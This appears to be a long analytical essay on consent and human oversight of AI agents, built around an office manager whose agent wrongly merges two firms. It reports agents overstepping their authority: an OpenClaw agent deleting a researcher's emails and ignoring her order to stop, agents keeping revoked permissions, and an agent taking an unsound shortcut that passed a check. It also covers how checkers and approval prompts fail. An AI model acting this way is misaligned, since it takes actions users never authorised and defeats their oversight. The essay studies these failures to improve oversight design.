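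How the agent picks the records it will change may still matter to the manager, even though it is part of the technique. A patient doesn't need to ask how the surgical team tells her left kidney from her right, because hospitals have checks for that. But an agent that treats firms with the same name as one firm may have no such check, and the manager, who knows there are two Calders, could have supplied one.

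Millum and Bromwich's theory also needs adjusting to fit software. It compares what the patient understood with what the doctor meant, but it is unclear who means anything by a permission prompt. A model may have generated the wording, and nobody at the company was thinking about supplier 1187. One could ask instead what a reasonable office manager would take the prompt to propose. This departs from Millum and Bromwich's view, which counts only what two people actually communicate, but it holds the company responsible for the wording it controls. They excuse Vincent's doctor if she had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, whereas a company that knows most office managers can't read commands has good reason to suspect one.

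### How far a permission reaches

People who understand a request can still disagree later about what it covered. O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent attaches to a description and doesn't automatically extend to the consequences of what is described or to its more specific details. For example, someone can consent to a genetic test without having consented to receive the bad news that follows.

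Taken strictly, this would make it nearly impossible to permit a kind of act, since every actual merge is more specific than "merge duplicates". Vincent's case suggests a workable limit, which is that permission covers whatever falls under the narrowest category both sides had in mind.

The manager might permit a single act, such as merging "Calder Services 2" into "Calder Services". This is easy to check, but the manager may agree only because they think both entries are for the same firm. In O'Neill's terms, they consented to correcting a duplicate entry, not to combining the records of two businesses. If the prompt showed both tax numbers, the company has disclosed what it should, and the misunderstanding seems to be the manager's own.

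That complaint is weaker when the permission covers a kind of act. "Merge any suppliers with matching names" includes the two Calders whether or not the manager remembered them, just as "any medical needle" included the large one. The manager may regret the rule, but they authorised what it produced. "Merge any suppliers with the same tax number" would not have affected the electricians.

The manager typed a goal, "Remove the duplicate suppliers." That goal didn't cover the Calder merge, because the two firms aren't duplicates. Other merges are harder to classify. Suppose a plumbing company appears twice because it has two branches that share a tax number but have separate bank accounts. The manager had never thought about branches, so there may be no fact about whether they meant to include this pair. If asked afterwards, they would be making a new decision rather than reporting an earlier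 one.

A goal leaves the means open too. "Remove" could mean merge, deactivate or delete. An agent could also settle the doubtful cases by emailing suppliers in the manager's name to ask for their bank details, which the manager neither allowed nor ruled out. In *The Interposition Problem*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Stefano Valente describes a user who says "handle my inbox" and whose agent sends a reply committing them to a financial arrangement. Saying that such a user tacitly agreed is open to O'Neill's warning that the idea of tacit consent stretches too far, because people would then have consented to everything they failed to forbid.

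Accepting a risk is different from permitting an act. The manager might say, "I know you'll get a few wrong, go ahead." Some philosophers think a patient's consent stays valid if she knows she understands the treatment poorly and still wants it, and the same could be true of the manager's consent. But a patient who accepts that the surgeon may injure nearby tissue hasn't agreed to lose the wrong organ, and a manager who accepts some mistaken merges hasn't agreed to let the agent delete invoices. The manager also needs some idea of how bad the mistakes could be, or the acceptance has no limit.

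### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents also overstep when the scope is clear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions. Emily had asked only for suggestions. Because she loses nothing she wanted, the agent would still pass a safety test that looked for harm.

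The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. The agent is technically able to post, but never needs to do so to finish the task. It can also ask a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses improper proposals but volunteers nothing.

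Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

The researchers built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, so an ordinary user can't conclude that one task in five will go this way, although the researchers put it roughly like that. But they counted only the actions on each list, so they may have missed some overstepping. They also used only tasks whose boundaries can be written down in advance, which excludes cases like the plumber's two branches.

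Agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as those that didn't, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). When agents consulted the user before finishing, they overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. Asking may well help, but agents may also ask more often when the boundary is easy to notice. In addition, the simulated user never got tired or approved something by mistake.

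### Withdrawing permission during the work

A patient who has agreed to a treatment several times can still change her mind, and treating her anyway would wrong her. A user can also withdraw an agent's permission, but only if they find out in time that the agent is doing something they want to stop and have a way to stop it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on aligning AI systems with what people want, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox and had gained her trust. The agent then began deleting emails from her real inbox without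 her permission.

Summer Yue ordered an OpenClaw agent to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. By then she had lost more than 200 emails, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026).

Çıtak attributes the failure to compaction, in which the software shortens a long history to fit the model's working memory. The much larger inbox apparently pushed out the instruction to wait. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because her question had just repeated the instruction to the model.

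Yue had never permitted the deletions, so they were unauthorised even before she told the agent to stop. Her order withdrew whatever permission remained. She could see the problem but couldn't act on it from where she was. By contrast, a stop button doesn't help the manager who goes to lunch, because the manager doesn't know that the agent is merging the wrong firms.

It seems reasonable to require that the user can see and stop an agent's work or, if not, that the work has narrow limits and another competent watcher. A surgical patient under anaesthetic can't see the operation or withdraw, and her consent is still valid. But she agreed to one operation that ends within hours, and she is watched throughout by people who know what she agreed to. An agent may run for weeks with nobody watching.

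Telling an agent to stop is not always enough to stop it. *CoSec* (2026) tested agents in settings where people's permissions changed partway through, and classified 795 security failures that followed such changes. In 29.9% of them the agent continued with earlier jobs, memories or transactions, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission it no longer had. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if an agent has handed work to other agents, a withdrawal of permission may not reach them all. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's login credentials and halt any actions still waiting to run.

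Users may be unable to tell from conversation whether their "no" will hold, because two agents might both answer "Of course" but handle the refusal differently. *A Life of Its Own* compares the code of several personal agents. One of them, N.E.K.O, has code that pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Another, GAIA, relies on a written instruction to the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so the refusal lasts only as long as the model follows that instruction.

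### People who choose not to look

Some people prefer not to watch their agents, even when they could. For their November 2026 study of companion agents, Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own. One had gone to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters by hand would have been easier, but she wanted him to be able to "keep some things private from me". The researchers didn't establish whether she later read the letters or what limits she had placed on sending them.

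She seems to have consented even though she didn't see the letters, because she built the arrangement, understood it, and intended it to work without her seeing them. In medicine, patients sometimes ask a doctor to spare them the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such requests as fairly easy to accept if the patient can change her mind and ask for the details at any time. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford talk, Gopal Sreenivasan goes further and argues that valid consent doesn't require understanding the standard disclosure at all.

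So the answer for the companion's owner depends on whether she can start looking at the letters again. If the software kept them where she could never read them, she would have given up a way of finding out when to withdraw her permission. Ethicists are warier of permission that patients can't take back, and it may be impossible to waive the right to leave a medical trial.

Her choice can make the agent's letter-writing permissible as far as she is concerned without excusing her if a letter does harm. Someone who arranges not to know what an agent sends may be to blame for that arrangement. Another participant had her companion ask for confirmation before it ordered takeaway food. That protects her money, but a letter can reveal other people's secrets, and those people had no say in the first participant's choice not to read what her agent sent.

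### People who never agreed

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU regulator, recommended a rule that analysis based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data appears in the messages.

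An agent with access to a user's inbox puts everyone who has written to that user in Carol's position. *Who are you?* (2026) studies an AI system that imitates a person using their message archive. The study removed other people's names, which protected them but can make the system worse at recalling useful information. The paper suggests building consent into the messaging platform, which could notify the other person in a conversation, respect a refusal, and cut off access later.

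Requiring consent from everyone an agent's actions affect would go too far. A business doesn't need the electricians' permission to correct its own supplier list, but they have a right to be paid, which the manager can't waive for them. Sharing Carol's secrets may require her consent, while changing a supplier's record requires care, and the manager's click provides neither. For the same reason, a manager who says "I know you'll get a few wrong" can accept the risk of losses to the business, but not the risk of losses to its suppliers.

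### Privacy notices and standing permissions

Companies have long relied on privacy notices to get broad permission in advance, but most people click through them unread. O'Neill argues that more fine print can't solve this kind of problem, because there is already more of it than anyone has time to deal with. Even someone who read every word couldn't foresee all the later uses of their data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of people whose images ended up in a facial recognition tool for police and government surveillance.

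The set-up screen where the manager gave the agent editing rights looks much like a privacy notice, since it covered actions nobody had yet thought of. Mateescu would not accept it as authorisation, because legitimate delegation can't come from broadly accepting a platform's general conditions.

People can give valid permission for things they can't foresee. US regulations let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial without being asked each time. Manson and O'Neill's view helps explain why this could be acceptable. A general permission can still make clear which rights the person is waiving and which they are keeping. A typical privacy notice fails because its readers can't tell where the permission ends or how to withdraw it.

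*Delegation Rights* sets a demanding standard for such permissions. Users should know which data the agent can see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need separate confirmation. They should also be able to end its authority without closing their account. The manager could meet most of this standard in a few lines: "Until Friday, merge entries that have the same tax number and the same bank account. Ask me about anything else. Keep a copy of every record you change." This standing consent seems better than a click on each merge. It would have protected the electricians and sent the plumber's branches back to the manager for a decision.

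People may not write limits like these even when they get the chance. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could set standing rules for an agent, and they chose "ask" for most of them. When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

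## Approving actions, approving plans and setting limits in advance

A user can approve an agent's work at several points. The office manager could approve each command as the agent reaches it, approve a plan before the work starts, or set limits and let the agent work within them. The manager could also let the agent make changes and undo the bad ones, or leave the decisions to an automatic checker. These arrangements differ in what the manager has to understand and in who decides whatever the manager leaves open.

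### Permission prompts

To answer a permission prompt well, the user has to understand what the action will do and be paying attention when the prompt appears.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

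Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automatic checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed 6 that they had refused. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110 commands, about one in ten.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected anything dangerous in a paid coding exercise.

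If the testers didn't expect danger, the result may not carry over to ordinary work. They used an environment set up for the study and risked none of their own projects, so a developer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. How often the checker stops harmless work therefore matters too.

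In Anthropic's data from real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, more than the 93% it reported earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

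People who approve 97% of prompts may still be reading them. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The tester study is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command the testers should have refused.

There are signs of the same habit in real projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review agent-written code. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more often and the rest less often. The effort they put into comments suggested habit more than a well-founded growth in trust. These reviewers were judging code rather than permission prompts, but they too were answering the same kind of request repeatedly.

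### How little an approval shows

Suppose that one prompt in every 1,000 contains a dangerous command, so that a million prompts contain 1,000 of them. If users approve 97% of all prompts and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, they approve 970,000 commands, of which 864 are dangerous. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then:

(0.001 × 0.864) / 0.97 ≈ 0.00089, or about 0.089%

The chance was 0.1% before anyone looked, so the approval removed only about a ninth of the risk. For users who have already answered 50 prompts and refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, the figure would be about 0.098%, almost no reduction.

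This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an approval rate from real work with a refusal rate from a test, and the figure of one in 1,000 is invented. With a different figure, approval would still reduce the risk by about the same proportion. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, for example, approval would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.89%. The reduction is small because, on these figures, people approve dangerous commands almost as readily as everything else.

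Users would refuse 30,000 of the million commands, and 136 of those, or about 0.45%, would be dangerous. That is more than four times the starting rate, but nearly all the refused commands would still be harmless.

If the accounting software logs the merge as "approved by user", the employer still knows very little about whether the merge was safe or whether anyone checked it. The approval is also a poor guide to what the manager would want next time. Salerno and colleagues advise companies not to treat repeated approvals as a request for automatic approval, because users may only be tired or facing a deadline.

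### How practitioners answer prompts

Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 study used a survey and interviews with 18 practitioners to examine how people who use agents for software work explain their decisions. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

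People probably overstate how carefully they read prompts. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, one would expect more than 13.6% to refuse a clearly dangerous command. But the two figures come from different groups, and careful reading doesn't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

About three quarters of practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so for requests they didn't expect. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These rules of thumb are sensible, but they might not have protected the electricians, because someone would expect an agent tidying a supplier list to change a display name.

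When Salerno and colleagues asked what people would change, 56.1% wanted finer controls over permissions or resources, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time.

Even a refusal can leave the user unsure what they have decided. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent while debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If the manager refuses to let the agent merge the two Calders, it might deactivate one of them instead. The study recommends giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

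### Prompts that show consequences

Prompts also fail because they show the wrong thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the user had too little information because the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

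Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval prompts that show the user more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

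In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0% of these bad requests with an ordinary prompt, 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also showed the original instruction and a full log. They approved 24.2% with the fourth interface, which used the same facts to state the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

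Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may help more than showing a full log, but this is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence prompt, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People using the consequence prompt took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as those using the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

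Half a minute is reasonable for 12 decisions but not for hundreds a day. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, since half of what they saw was bad. The results therefore support detailed prompts for a few important actions. The manager could spare half a minute for a prompt such as "Both firms' bills will be paid into one bank account" if 200 trivial prompts hadn't come before it.

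### Approving a plan

When a user approves a plan, they decide on a method, usually once and before the agent carries out any steps. They have to understand what the steps will do to records the agent may not have looked at yet. The agent then decides everything the plan leaves open, such as which suppliers count as a pair.

People seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan is in plain language and arrives when the user is thinking about the task. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, even if they haven't found a mistake in it. The figure also doesn't show how many accepted plans were faulty.

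*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on plans whose quality the researchers knew. Participants were given six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. About half could edit the agent's plan, about half could step in while the agent carried it out, and some could do both.

Three of the six plans had flaws. Only 3% to 27% of the people in each group judged correctly whether to trust those plans, and being able to edit them made no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible.

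Editing helped with the worst plan, which had combined two actions in one step. When nobody could edit it, the agent missed a transaction and no one got the right result. When participants could edit it, between 10% and 13% of them got the right result. But participants also damaged plans that had been perfect, lowering their average quality from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Across the six tasks, involving participants in planning did not consistently improve accuracy. Newer agents make better plans, so users may find fewer mistakes to correct and have more chances to damage a good plan.

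In another task the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Approving the plan couldn't prevent that. Among participants who could intervene during the work, 22% to 23% got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. The manager's plan has the same weakness because it doesn't name the two Calders.

A later check could catch such a mistake. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm steps along the way rather than only at the end. The manager could approve the method first and then the list of pairs, with their tax numbers. The manager would then make two decisions instead of dozens, and the one about the pairs would draw on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

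Plans may do more for people's sense of control than for their results. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a spreadsheet agent produced similar work whether it planned first or acted directly. Participants almost never used the controls for changing the plan, yet they said the controls made them feel in charge. Developers who tried the planning tool in *Waypoint* (2026) also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself.

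That willingness matters because approving a plan often replaces watching the work. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said a well-structured plan let them stop monitoring, and one had agents run "for days without interruption". This is a benefit if the plan is good and the agent follows it. But a user who approves a flawed plan because it sounds convincing, and then stops monitoring, gives up the chance to catch the mistake later.

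Making people answer questions about a plan might help them think harder. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

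People who considered the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically reliable only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with people who had answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions, so it is unclear whether such general questions help. The manager might do better with a specific question, such as "Do you deal with any separate firms that have the same name?"

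### Limits on folders, tools and spending

A user who sets limits in advance decides what the agent may access or change, and the agent decides what to do within those limits. The user doesn't have to follow each step but has to foresee which kinds of action could cause harm. Where the user sets no limit, the deployer's or provider's default applies.

The choice of limit matters a great deal. If the manager had denied the agent the merge tool, the electricians would have kept their own record. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, because a merge costs nothing, and neither would confining the agent to the supplier list, where the damage happened. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

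Limits set in advance can also give users less control than they appear to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and a technical record marked approval as unnecessary. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users couldn't revoke access to a folder during the session in which they had granted it, and an old session still had its access when they reopened it.

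These products may have changed since. But someone who selects "Needs approval" believes they will decide whether each action goes ahead, and if a model sometimes decides instead without their knowledge, they have no reason to monitor the agent.

Users can also set limits that don't restrict the agent at all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

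People who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for people who had help from the model. The difference between the rule-setters and those who had the model's help was not reliable after correction for multiple tests. The rules themselves allowed few of the unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

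The broad categories partly explain this. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. But a "never" rule for private information wouldn't have blocked any assigned task, and 23 of the 35 people who set rules still chose "ask". When the agent did ask, people who set rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. The groups didn't see the same mix of actions, so the study can't show that setting rules made people more lenient. Participants felt equally in control whichever system they used.

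The paper suggests narrower rules, based on things like the recipient, amount or purpose. A $20 cap on unrequested purchases would have stopped the lounge pass, though not the $12 travel insurance that the agent also tried to buy. Software could propose such rules based on what a user repeatedly allows, but the user would have to confirm them so that a habit of clicking "Allow" doesn't become a standing permission.

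### Undo

Undo lets the user judge an action after seeing its result, instead of having to predict it. The manager might not recognise a merge from the command but could easily spot afterwards that a supplier was missing. They would still have to notice the change, know that it was reversible, and act before it had further effects. If they do nothing, the agent's decision stands, but this doesn't mean they approved it, because they may never have looked.

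Claude Code already relies partly on undo. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without sending each edit to the checker, because the user can review and reverse the edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* proposes a short countdown for reversible actions. The user could cancel during the countdown or undo the action afterwards. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't.

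Users seem to care about this difference. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks, including one with email, which nobody can reliably take back once it has reached someone else. They wanted to approve the agent's actions far more in the email task than in any other, and they trusted it least there.

A merge is harder to classify. The accounting software could keep both original records and offer to separate them, which would fully restore the supplier list. But if the manager learns of the merge only when the electricians complain, separating the records won't recover money already paid to the cleaners. A countdown of a few seconds wouldn't help a manager who is at lunch. Holding payments to newly merged suppliers for a few days would be more useful, because it would give people time to notice the mistake while it could still be reversed.

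### Leaving the decision to a checker

A user who relies on an automatic checker decides only that a model should judge the agent's actions for them. They don't need to understand each command, but they need a rough idea of what the checker will treat as permission.

Some users never decided to delegate. Claude Code used to ask before running commands unless the user changed the setting. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on three of those plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, but Anthropic made the choice for everyone else on these plans unless an administrator had set a default for the team.

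The provider also writes most of the rules. According to Anthropic, the checker treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a project's code) doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. The default settings include more than twenty rules about what to block, but users can change them, add exceptions and choose which outside services to trust.

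At its best, the checker notices when an agent's action goes beyond what the user requested. For example, someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The checker caught the mismatch, whereas a tired person might have seen the word "billing" and clicked "Allow".

In an earlier evaluation, the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a checker that blocks 0.4% of harmless commands and 89% of dangerous ones would reduce the share of dangerous commands among those allowed from 0.1% to about 0.011%. With the 17% miss rate, the share would be about 0.017%. These figures come from different tests and different versions of the checker, but both results are much lower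 than the 0.089% for human approval.

Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work. Another limitation is that a model did the grading.

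This doesn't show that the checker is better than an attentive person who knows the business. The manager, for example, knows there are two Calders, while the checker lacks that information. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and recommends that users keep doing that review themselves.

A checker's protection also depends on what happens after it finds a problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved them 46.1% of the time, so its judgement protected people only if they agreed with it. Claude Code's checker usually blocks the action instead.

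Anthropic designed the checker never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. A user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This takes more effort than clicking "Allow" and makes it much clearer that the user has decided.

The Calder merge would probably not fall into such a category. If a checker allowed it while the manager was at lunch, no person would have decided to combine the two firms. The manager would have asked for a tidy list, the provider would have written rules about what counts as permission, and the employer would have changed those rules or left them alone.

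## Whether records of an agent's work let people catch its errors

A manager who was away while an agent finished a job can still check the trace for mistakes. This helps only if the manager can spot the wrong step and the trace is accurate, and studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt both.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

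- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
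- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

If the manager can cancel a merge in the accounting software and wants every supplier to get paid, they have causal power and fitting intentions. But a trace that records the merge as a change of display name doesn't give them epistemic access, and by the two-hundredth line they may have stopped paying attention. For epistemic access, the manager only needs to know enough to prevent the harm.

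Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This seems too simple. A manager who was too lazy to open the trace didn't know about the merge, so by this definition they weren't responsible for failing to stop it. Most accounts of derivative blame would disagree, because the ignorance was the manager's own fault. The four conditions work better as a test of whether someone is overseeing an agent than of whether they are to blame.

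In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight differently. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks, and concluded that overseers need knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge is understanding what the agent can and can't do in general, and observation is seeing what it did this time. Someone can have either without the other. For example, an accountant may know that agents confuse similar names but be unable to see today's merges.

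Passi and Singh ask employers to give overseers time, training and authority, and don't list attention or good intentions. Putting the burden on employers is more useful, because an overseer with ten minutes for 200 traces will fail however conscientious they are. Sterz and colleagues would probably agree, since they count time pressure and badly designed jobs among the obstacles to oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their conditions and suggests that more satisfying oversight jobs could also encourage fitting intentions.

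The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### A right answer from a wrong method

One of the laboratory's tasks shows why it can be worth checking an agent's process as well as its result. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and they asked an agent to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group.

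That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. With a less typical fly, the same method would have produced a wrong result.

But a process can also look right when it isn't. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, explained that the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

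Ryo had a quick check for bigger mistakes. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so he plotted both and looked for lines that rose and fell in opposite phase. This takes seconds and requires knowledge of flies but not of the agent's code. The manager could do something similar with a list of merged pairs that shows each firm's bank account. A pair with two different accounts would be worth investigating, and the manager could spot it without being able to read the agent's commands.

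People can't realistically read the whole record. In a system Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

### Three attempts to make a trace easier to check

Better design could help people find the important parts of a long trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies at Microsoft and the University of Washington (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

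Participants in the opening study gave the agent three errands. Only one of nine completed pizza orders went wrong, compared with five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

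The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification and about six and a half with each of the others. Each format came with different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were.

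People who accepted wrong answers often did so because the agent's approach made sense to them. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart, which focused most on the process, may have encouraged this. The manager's plan to merge suppliers with matching names sounds reasonable in the same way.

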